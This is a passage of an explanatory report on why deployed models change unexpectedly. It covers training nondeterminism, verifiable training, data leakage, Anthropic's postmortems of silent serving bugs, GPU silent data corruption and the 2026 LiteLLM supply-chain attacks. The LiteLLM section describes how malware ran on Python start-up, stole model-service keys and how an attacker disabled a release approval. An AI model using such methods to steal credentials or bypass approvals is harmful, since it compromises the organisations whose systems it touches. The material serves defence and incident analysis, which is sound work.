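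Broad measures vary less between runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) added 45 runs to an existing family of small language models and found that training mostly followed the same course, apart from a few outliers. Fine-tuning results can vary more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the seed moved scores by about twice the ±3.4-point uncertainty that came from having only 1,000 test questions.

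### The price of determinism

Engineers can now repeat a training run and get the same weights if they use a single type of chip. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, fixing the seed alone did not make the fine-tuning runs repeatable, but using the software's deterministic mode did, with no extra overhead at that small scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek built deterministic kernels for all its training and serving, partly to make debugging easier, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls the slowdown "minimal". In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) got exactly the same results on every healthy machine they used, so any mismatch pointed to a faulty chip.

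Slowdowns were much larger in older tests. Zhuang and colleagues found that deterministic training took between 101% and 211% of the normal GPU time for ten widely used image networks, and up to 746% for a test network on the oldest GPU. The slowdown depends on which operations a model uses and how much work engineers have put into their deterministic versions, so results for image networks on old GPUs are weak evidence of how much a language model would slow down today.

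### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with a fast serving program (the sampler) and update the weights with a separate program (the trainer). Both load the same weights, but their kernels round differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The standard method assumes that training is on-policy, meaning that the answers come from exactly the model being trained, but with two programs this is only approximately true.

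A correction called importance weighting multiplies each token's contribution by

r = p(trainer) / p(sampler)

If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.55, the token counts 1.1 times, because the sampler produces it less often than the trainer would.

Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems in three ways. Without the correction, the reward collapsed partway through training. The loss spiked around step 318, and the gap between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities jumped at about the same time. The gap was measured as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. With the correction, training went smoothly and the gap stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. The third run used no correction, but batch-invariant kernels made the sampler and the trainer match bit for bit.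 The gap was exactly zero, and training again went smoothly.

The experiment shows that rounding differences can make a training run collapse, and that either remedy can prevent it. It included only one run of each kind, so it can't show how often a collapse would happen.

Later methods make the two programs match with less slowdown and on more hardware setups. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes kernels that add numbers in the same order even when the two programs split the model across different numbers of GPUs. Xin and colleagues get an exact match at close to normal speed by fixing the choice of kernels in the trainer as well as the sampler.

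### Repeating a run on a different chip

The hospital's auditor may not own the same type of GPU as the contractor. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found that repeated training runs gave identical weights on the same type of GPU but different weights on different types, even with the same software, seed and deterministic settings.

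One remedy is to calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each layer. Differences between GPUs appear in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two permitted numbers. For example, if both parties round to whole numbers, and the contractor's GPU computes 2.4999 while the auditor's computes 2.5001, the contractor gets 2 and the auditor gets 3. To prevent this, the contractor logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

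The auditor must not copy the contractor's rounding direction for every value. If the contractor gets 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, but the auditor gets 3.0001, rounding up as well would give the auditor 4. The contractor therefore records a direction only for values far enough from a permitted number, and marks the rest "ignore".

Both parties also hash the weights at regular intervals and store the hashes in a Merkle tree, where each hash above the bottom row summarises the two below it. If the top hashes match, the weights match at every checkpoint. If they don't, the parties work down the tree to the first checkpoint where the weights differ, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to recompute only the interval leading up to that checkpoint.

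Srivastava and colleagues trained an image network with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. The weights came out identical for every pairing of three types of Nvidia GPU. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

Storage is a bigger burden. The log took 18 to 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 MB per step for the image network, or about 7 terabytes over the image network's 100 passes through its data. Almost all of those entries were unnecessary, but nobody can yet predict which ones the auditor will need.

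A dishonest contractor could influence the trained model by choosing which way to round. But it could only pick among models that the agreed data and settings might have produced anyway, so Srivastava and colleagues think it could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way. The auditor must also see the data and the weights, which a company with a secret model may refuse to share. Nobody has yet adapted the method to training spread over many chips, which is how companies train large models.

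### Repeatable and wrong

An exact rerun can show that the contractor did what it said. It will also repeat any mistake in the test, so it can't show that fine-tuning made the model better at sorting letters.

One such mistake is data leakage, a link between the inputs and the right answer that exists only because of how researchers collected or processed the data. It usually makes a model look better than it is. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) includes the example of a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. At the hospital, two letters about the same patient might be split between the training set and the test set, or a letter might carry a stamp that staff added after the consultant had marked it urgent.

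Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that came with complete code and data. Four claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Correcting the leakage eliminated the advantage in three papers and shrank it from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

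Two researchers counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they write that they suspect this is a vast underestimate, because researchers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the studies they check. The list does not show what share of all papers have leakage, and a paper on it may still have reached a true conclusion.

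Luck can also produce a false finding, even when the data contains no mistakes. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested whether language models learn faster if they first train on an artificial language. With identical settings, this first stage helped some models in one run and hurt them in another. A deterministic rerun of a lucky run would reproduce the same gain every time.

Shared code and exact reruns still make errors easier to find, because a critic can correct one step and see what changes. But to learn whether fine-tuning helped, the hospital should have the contractor train the model several times with different seeds and test each resulting model on letters from patients who are not in the training data.

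## How do software bugs and faulty chips change a model nobody meant to change?

Suppose the hospital accepts the contractor's model, and a month later its labels get worse although nobody has changed the weights. Staff would notice a crash at once, but a silent error (a software fault that worsens outputs without a crash or warning) can last for weeks because each wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

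### Three bugs in one month

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) gives a detailed account of silent errors in a service with millions of users. Anthropic runs Claude, its family of language models, on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs made some of Claude's answers worse.

From 5 August, the first bug sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which engineers had set up for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change to how the service spreads its load increased the share of misdirected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up questions were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's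 programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, while other users noticed nothing.

The second bug began on 25 August, when engineers gave the TPU servers a faulty configuration that occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai or Chinese word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

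The third bug was in a compiler, and it had a longer history.

### How the most probable token went missing

To choose each token, Claude's software takes the most probable tokens in order until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest. It then picks one of the remaining tokens at random according to their probabilities. This is called top-p sampling. On TPUs, each model runs across many chips, so the chips have to exchange data to rank the tokens.

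In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, when it should always have picked that token. They added a workaround for this case. The cause was mixed precision: the model computed its probabilities in BF16, but part of the TPU works in 32 bits, and by default the compiler, XLA, may convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. Steps that should have agreed on the top token were therefore comparing numbers with different rounding.

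A mismatch in numerical precision can make a model drop its most likely token. In a simplified example, that token has a probability of 0.7005. One step works in 32 bits and records 0.7005 as the maximum. Another step keeps only tokens that reach this maximum, but it holds the same probability in BF16, where the nearest available number is about 0.6992. Because 0.6992 is below 0.7005, the second step discards the token.

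In late August 2025, engineers rewrote this code to remove the mismatch. They also removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer needed, and this exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had hidden for months. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an operation called approximate top-k, which by design can make mistakes among the least probable tokens. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the bug in one model, Haiku 3.5, and believes it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

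The bug was hard to catch because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as which operations ran just before it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision. The repair also changed the model's behaviour slightly. Different tokens may now fall just inside the top-p threshold, and Anthropic warns that a few users may need to readjust that setting.

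### Why the tests missed all three

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small group of users. These did not show the decline users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token may not affect the final answer that a benchmark scores. The evaluations were also noisy. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not at first connect them with that day's routine change.

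Average scores can also hide rare faults. If every misrouted request in early August had received a wrong answer, the score on a benchmark sent through the same router would have fallen by at most 0.8 points. Anthropic reports how many requests were misrouted but not how much worse the answers were, so the real drop could have been much smaller. A benchmark sent directly to a correctly configured server would have shown no drop. The company has since developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken software more reliably, and it said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

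### The same model inside a changed product

In spring 2026, users complained again, this time about a decline in the quality of Claude Code. The servers and the API (the interface other companies' programs use to reach Claude) were working normally this time. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the model.

Anthropic made the first change knowingly. On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users objected to the change, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

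The second change was meant to save money. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request, so the model can see why it took its previous steps. On 26 March, engineers added a rule to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later turn in the session. The model had less and less record of its reasoning, and it became forgetful and repetitive.

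The third change was a line added on 16 April to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model. The line set a limit of 25 words between actions and, normally, 100 words in the final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

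The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and daily use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most of the sessions engineers examined. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its models for review, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

Nobody could have found these problems by checking the weights or by running a benchmark through the API. If the hospital buys a finished product instead of running a model itself, the vendor's prompt and default settings are part of the validated configuration, and the vendor can change them overnight.

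### How common are silent errors?

Both of these accounts come from one company that chose to publish them. Open-source projects offer a wider view because anyone can read their bug reports. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs in five programs that run language models, including vLLM. About 65% caused a crash and 13% produced unexpected output. Only 12 bugs gave no outward sign. In eight of those, a conversion tool wrote a model file that looked complete but was wrong. One tool converted a damaged file without warning.

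These figures count only the problems people reported. Crashes are obvious, but a slightly worse answer is counted only if someone notices it, suspects the software and convinces its developers, so silent errors are probably more common than the counts suggest. Where users did report strange text, the most common sign was garbled characters (36%), followed by meaningless sentences (20%). The hospital's software writes only one word for each letter, so a wrong "routine" would look the same as a correct one.

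Bugs in training software can be just as hard to trace. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, studied 308 resolved bugs in three widely used programs. In one case, the software that feeds examples to the model kept loading identical prompts. Nearly every type of cause could produce any of the four most common symptoms, so the symptom is little help in finding the cause. Even so, 48% of the bugs could be fixed by changing no more than ten lines of code.

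Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, looked specifically at silent errors in the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. They collected 70 that developers had already resolved. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score with text that still looked valid. The others included nonsense, endless repetition, different answers under different settings, and broken formatting. The causes were spread across the stack:

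- The serving program's own logic caused 30.6%.
- Errors in how the program described or configured a particular model, including its chat template, caused 25.5%.
- Kernels caused 24.5%. In one, numbers grew too large for their format.
- Numerical precision caused 19.4%, without any mistake in the logic. One program kept a long running total in BF16, and the rounding errors piled up.

The worst of these examples involves Gemma 3, a Google model. Some of its layers process only the most recent part of the text (a sliding window), while others process all of it. vLLM mistakenly applied the window to every layer, and developers spent months looking for the bug in the wrong places. Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by nearly 30%. When asked to total a food order, the model set out its sums in tidy steps and got $100, while the same weights in Hugging Face's library correctly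 gave $29.

Several of the errors that Gu and colleagues reproduced appear only when the model is split across GPUs. The hospital could test its model on one GPU, split it across two for speed, and then get garbled text or lower accuracy.

### Finding the fault by comparison

When developers suspect a silent error, they often run the same model in a slower program they trust, called a reference implementation. Gu and colleagues found that developers did this in about half of the cases they studied. Comparing the final answers shows that something is wrong but not where, so developers also compare the numbers that pass between the model's components.

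This is slow work by hand. The two programs divide up the model differently, and one may compute in a single step what the other does in three. EKKA uses a language model to match up the components and write the code that puts their outputs into the same form. It then has to separate bugs from ordinary rounding, which it does with an error ratio for each component:

R = ‖X(T) − Y‖ / (‖X(R) − Y‖ + ε)

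X(T) is the component's output in the suspect program and X(R) is its output in the reference, both at low precision. Y is the reference's output at full precision. The double bars denote the size of a list of numbers, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

For example, a component might output a single number whose full-precision value is 1.000. If the reference gives 1.004 and the suspect program gives 1.005, the ratio of the suspect program's error to the reference's is 0.005 / 0.004 = 1.25. The two are about equally inaccurate, so the difference is probably rounding. If the suspect program gives 1.040 instead, the ratio is 10. EKKA sets the limit at 1.5. In the team's tests, 99% of correct components had ratios of 1.41 or less, and the faulty ones ranged from 3.13 to more than 1,000.

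A faulty component passes bad numbers to all the components after it, so they look faulty too. EKKA therefore searches for the earliest point from which the ratio stays high. It ignores a single spike, which usually means EKKA matched two outputs incorrectly.

In tests on 17 reproduced bugs, EKKA could name three suspects per attempt. It identified the faulty component on the first attempt 80% of the time and within five attempts 88% of the time. Two general-purpose coding agents given the same bug reports did clearly worse. A diagnosis costs about $30. The team left out some bugs that needed special hardware, very large models or unusual traffic, so the 80% applies to bugs that can be reproduced with reasonable effort. EKKA is also less suitable for faulty chips and for errors in how a program handles many requests at once. It would probably have missed Anthropic's routing error, in which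 requests went to the wrong server but every component there worked correctly.

Developers also compare training runs. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, compares two runs bit for bit, because averages such as the loss are too noisy to show where the runs diverged.

All of these methods assume that the reference is right. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*. They had a language model read old bug reports, find functions that do similar jobs and write tests for the same kind of mistake. They found 31 unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, on which both vLLM and Hugging Face's library rely. About 74% of the bugs were more than three years old, and 96% would have escaped a comparison between a CPU and a GPU because both gave the same wrong result. Some of the categories are minor, such as misleading messages,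 so the 31 bugs did not necessarily all change models' answers.

### The right model with the wrong input

In one of four open cases that EKKA diagnosed, vLLM left out the beginning-of-text token for Gemma 3, which lowered the model's score in mathematics. Ollama had the opposite fault and added an extra token. In both cases the weights and arithmetic were correct, but the model received its input in a form it had not been trained on.

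Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, measured how much harm such a mismatch can do. They trained a small network to outline a fetus's head in an ultrasound image, and their software calculates the circumference from that outline. The average error was 2.34 mm on images from hospital machines. They then tested the same network on images from a $1,350 handheld probe.

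The network expects images one and a half times as wide as they are high, but the handheld images are taller than they are wide. The simplest solution is to squeeze each image into the expected shape, which flattens the head to less than half its length in one direction. This gave an average error of 49.45 mm, on heads with an average circumference of 312 mm. The alternative is to shrink the image without distorting it, fill the empty space with black, find the head, and run the network again on a close-up. That reduced the error to 16.12 mm, and leaving out the close-up step did almost as well.

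The comparison covers only 18 patients, but the effect is large and came from the preparation alone. The software mapped each outline back to the original image before measuring it, so it did not simply measure a squashed head. Part of the remaining 16.12 mm error comes from the reference measurement, which a sonographer made on a different machine. On ten images that a sonographer had also measured directly, the network was off by 8.12 mm.

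Tests on the original images could never have revealed this choice. They already had the right proportions, so squeezing and padding gave identical results.

Engineers have known about such mismatches for years. *ML-EXray* (2021) tested image classifiers for phones by introducing one error in image preparation at a time. Putting pixel values on the wrong scale lowered accuracy by up to 20%, and rotating the image by 90 degrees lowered it by 21% to 39%, even though most of the models had trained on rotated images. Ordinary packages cause subtler differences. *SysNoise* (2023) explains that some libraries decode images with a faster, less exact method, and that two packages can resize the same image differently while nominally using the same algorithm.

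Such a mismatch could easily arise at the hospital if its 2,000 test letters came from an archive as clean text, while new letters arrive as scans that another program converts to text, with page headers and misread words included. Staff can check by sending a few archived letters through the live route and comparing the token numbers with those from the test.

### Chips that get the sum wrong

Even correct software on correct input can fail if the chip miscalculates. When faulty hardware gives a wrong result without reporting an error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Error-correcting codes protect a chip's memory but don't check its arithmetic. A stray particle can cause a single error, while a worn or badly made circuit can cause repeated ones.

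*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, which fits Google's estimate of one every week or two while it was training its Gemini models. At the same rate, a hospital with one GPU would have an incident about once every 220 years. This average is misleading, however, because the faults kept recurring on the same few devices. Most buyers will therefore never have a problem, though an unlucky one may have it repeatedly.

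Most of the incidents set off no alarms in the training software. One GPU had an estimated error rate of two in a billion. When the team trained a small model on it 50 times with identical settings, only one run went visibly wrong.

Lei's team detects errors in matrix multiplication with a checksum. For matrices A and B and a column of ones, written 1,

(A · B) · 1 = A · (B · 1)

The left side adds up each row of the finished product. The right side gives the same totals with much less computation, so a mismatch suggests an error. Rounding also causes small mismatches, and Ma and colleagues could not reliably detect errors with checksums on faulty machines. Lei's version uses the higher precision in which modern GPUs add up products internally, and it repeats suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle. The whole system slowed training by 0.86%.

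Ma and colleagues studied what such faults do to a model. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests, some after working normally in earlier training jobs. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, so any difference between the models came from the faulty machine.

The errors came in bursts. One machine computed correctly for 450 steps before its first error. Individual numbers could be wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the effect on the gradient was small, at most 5.1% of its size. When the team trained models from scratch, the loss on every faulty machine looked the same as on the healthy one, while the weights drifted steadily apart. They drifted at similar speeds on most machines, regardless of how often each machine produced errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that the hardware error only starts the drift and that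 training itself amplifies it, as it amplifies rounding differences.

The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On most of the faulty machines, the model was about as accurate as on the healthy machine, and its answers differed from the healthy machine's no more than they would have with another random seed. On one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on one set of questions, and the finished model answered none of them correctly, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's model. Similar jumps on other machines happened early enough for training to recover. A test of the finished model would easily catch a score of zero, but it could not show that a model with a normal score had been trained on a faulty chip.

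Stress tests catch only some defective chips. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and report that synthetic tests catch fewer than 40% of such devices. Lei's team, which also includes ByteDance staff, cites a figure of about 70% for offline tests. Both teams say tests miss defects because a fault may appear only in one kernel, one number format or one range of values, so a GPU can pass a general test and still fail on a particular model's data. Temperature, clock speed and memory-error counts looked normal on the defective GPUs.

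Only 25% of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared around a year later. So a chip that worked correctly when the hospital validated its model can develop a fault afterwards.

To find faulty GPUs, Zheng's team takes the exact work that went wrong, replays it on several groups of GPUs and looks for the group whose numbers differ. This requires deterministic training, which at ByteDance changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. Recording too much detail can make faults harder to find. On two defective GPUs, heavy monitoring made errors rarer, much as debugging tools altered the behaviour of Anthropic's compiler bug.

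### Faults that the loss does not show

To learn which errors matter most, researchers have to create them on purpose, because they can't control real faults. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the numbers that two small language models computed during training. They recorded the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end.

The lasting damage came mainly from errors in attention's queries and keys. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to set how much weight each one gets, then adds up their values using those weights. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at the time but left the largest deviations at the end. Errors in the values made the loss jump, but later training steps repaired most of the damage.

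Attention converts its scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so a wildly wrong score still produces a normal-looking weight, but for the wrong token. The model then learns from text it has weighted wrongly, and a monitor that checks for unusually large numbers does not detect the error.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, reached a different conclusion. In their experiments, almost all the measurable harm came from faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Queries and keys belong to the forward pass, in which the model computes its predictions. The two teams also measured harm differently. Altenbernd's team looked for effects larger than the variation between random seeds, about 0.006 in the loss. Xia's team repeated the same run without faults, and for one model those repeats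 differed by less than 0.0005. An effect between these sizes would count as harm in Xia's study but not in Altenbernd's. The teams also injected different kinds of fault, so neither result refutes the other, and both found that backward-pass errors do harm.

TrainSDC protects each part of the computation differently:

1. It computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. A mismatch reveals an error.
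2. For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much the numbers grow in selected layers and compares each GPU with the median of the others. If one stands out, the software discards the step and repeats it.
3. For the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before computing the gradient and divides the gradient by 2¹⁵ afterwards.

The third measure works because it changes which way a flipped bit moves a gradient. A BF16 number has eight exponent bits. Flipping one from 0 to 1 makes the number larger, which can distort the whole update, while flipping one from 1 to 0 makes it smaller, which does little harm when it is one number among millions. For example, flipping one exponent bit from 0 to 1 would multiply a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, by 65,536. After scaling, the gradient is 2⁻⁵ and that bit is already 1, so flipping it would divide the gradient by 65,536.

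In tests by Xia and colleagues, the method slowed training by 1.65% on a model with 1 billion weights and by 6.76% on one with 0.6 billion. When they corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, unprotected training broke down, while protected runs finished with a loss within 0.0007 of a fault-free run. When they corrupted only ten numbers at a time, the comparison between GPUs missed 31 of the 48 errors it was meant to catch on one model and 41 of 48 on the other. The final loss was still almost unchanged, mainly because of the scaling.

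These faults were simulated in small models, and the method assumes that an error will not recur in the same way. Real errors may recur. All the incidents that Lei's team confirmed came from permanently damaged GPUs, and some of Zheng's defective GPUs went wrong on every replay. If a chip makes the same mistake both times, the two fingerprints match and the check misses the error. Repeating the work on another chip is safer. Ma and colleagues propose keeping a spare machine that repeats a different machine's share of the work at each training step and compares the gradients.

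## How do attackers get in through software packages?

An attacker who wants to change a system or steal from it can tamper with one of the packages it depends on. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches its victims through a component they already trust. In 2026, attackers did this twice to LiteLLM, a package that lets a program call more than 100 language-model services in one common format. The company behind LiteLLM and several outside investigators published detailed accounts of both attacks.

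### One command, many packages

Suppose a programmer at the hospital wants a small tool that charts how many letters the model marks as urgent each week. She types one command, and pip, Python's standard installer, downloads the tool from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry where anyone can publish. The tool comes with a list of the other packages it needs and the acceptable versions of each. pip downloads those packages too, then the packages they need, and so on until it has them all. It normally takes the newest acceptable version of each. Her one command may install fifty packages, and she now depends on everyone who can publish a new version of any of them.

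LiteLLM is often installed as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions attackers published in March 2026. The 88% doesn't measure how many people installed those versions, because an application can fix the exact version of all its dependencies, even if the packages it uses would accept any version.

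PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates how many installations had no such protection. Users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 260,000 times in the two and a half hours that PyPI says the malicious versions were available. Users downloaded those versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest.

### When the malicious code runs

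A package's code can run at three moments. It can run during installation if pip builds the package from source, because the build may include the package's own scripts. It can also run when a program imports (loads) the package. Finally, it can run whenever Python starts, because Python checks its package folder for certain start-up files. If a start-up file's name ends in .pth, Python executes any line in it that begins with "import".

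In March the attackers published two compromised versions of LiteLLM 13 minutes apart, according to FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?*. The code in version 1.82.7, published at 10:39 UTC, ran only when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8, published at 10:52, included a .pth file that made its code run when any Python program started. The hospital's programmer would not have had to open her new charting tool for that code to run.

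The October version used the same method. This complicates cleanup because pip is itself a Python program, so starting it while the malicious files remain runs the malware again. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean summary of the investigations, warns victims to delete those files before using pip to install a clean version.

### Why machine-learning machines are attractive

A machine used to develop or serve models usually holds keys to cloud accounts. An attacker who steals these keys may be able to access the organisation's stored weights and training data, and can rent expensive GPUs at the organisation's expense.

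LiteLLM is a particularly good target because many organisations run it as a proxy, a server that forwards all their requests to language models. The proxy stores the keys for every model service they use, so one break-in can expose them all.

The October malware copied those keys from the proxy's database. It also took cloud credentials, browser passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, logins for AI coding tools such as Claude and Codex, and access tokens for Hugging Face. (An access token is a string of characters that software uses like a password, unrelated to the tokens that a model reads.) The malware encrypted all this and sent it to litellm.dev, an address registered eight days earlier that resembles LiteLLM's real one, which ends in .ai. Because of the encryption, victims who recorded their network traffic still can't read what was stolen.

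Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, which spreads programs across a group of machines. Trend Micro reports that if the March malware found suitable credentials there, it read secrets from the whole group and installed itself permanently on the underlying machines.

PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing credentials from a developer's machine, attackers use them to tamper with that developer's packages, and those packages infect more developers. The March attack on LiteLLM started with this kind of theft.

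### March 2026: a compromised security scanner

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, a free program that scans software for known security holes. BoostSecurity documented that on 19 March 2026 a group called TeamPCP took over an automated account belonging to the Trivy project and published a malicious version, 0.69.4. LiteLLM's release pipeline, the series of programs that tests, builds and publishes each new version, installed the newest Trivy on every run. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* notes that the pipeline neither pinned Trivy to a fixed version nor checked a hash, so it installed 0.69.4.

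The disaster also depended on two other mistakes, which Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, describe in *Security Townhall Updates*. All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing new versions to PyPI. A program that only needed to read the code could therefore read those credentials too.

On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. They did not change the public source code, so anyone inspecting it would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that users of the company's official Docker image (a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs) were safe. The image used pinned dependencies.

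Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch gives 46 minutes and 47,000 downloads. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry and quarantined the files itself, so its figures are probably the most reliable. Despite its 40-minute estimate, LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their machines.

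PyPI traces a second attack, on another widely used package, telnyx, to the same exposure through Trivy. Malicious versions of telnyx stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes.

### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. It moved publishing to a separate repository (a project's store of code on the website GitHub), began signing its Docker images, and stopped keeping a PyPI password. Less than seven months later, attackers got in again. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains how, and The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds exact times:

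1. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an experimental system in which AI agents propose changes to code. Staff soon noticed, replaced the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter that system and found a GitHub access token inside. The agents only needed permission to propose changes. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, and gave full control over every repository.
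3. At 22:11 UTC that day, the attacker ran automated jobs that collected access tokens from two engineers, and deleted the records of those jobs minutes later.
4. The attacker then tried to make the release pipeline take its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm". The change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get. On the morning of 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection and made the change anyway.
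5. The attacker started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Normally, the approval has to come from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule the same week so that it could publish fixes more often.
6. At about 11:40 UTC, the pipeline published version 1.107.0 on PyPI. Docker images followed seven minutes later.

The theft in the third step could have been a warning, but Zanki (2026) reported it only on 23 October, two days after the malicious release, in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*.

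In October, a researcher at the security company Upwind raised the alarm 26 minutes after publication. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23, after 1 hour 43 minutes. The last of the official Docker images, which had been the safe choice in March, stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them.

Park cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Fewer machines may have run the code, because automated systems make many downloads, some only to keep a copy.

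The damage inside LiteLLM is easier to establish. The attacker used the stolen credentials to enter several other systems, looking mainly for keys to language-model services. The company decided to replace every credential it had. Outside victims may not know for some time whether anyone will use their credentials, since LiteLLM's own master key had been exposed for more than four months before the attacker used it.

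### Other packages

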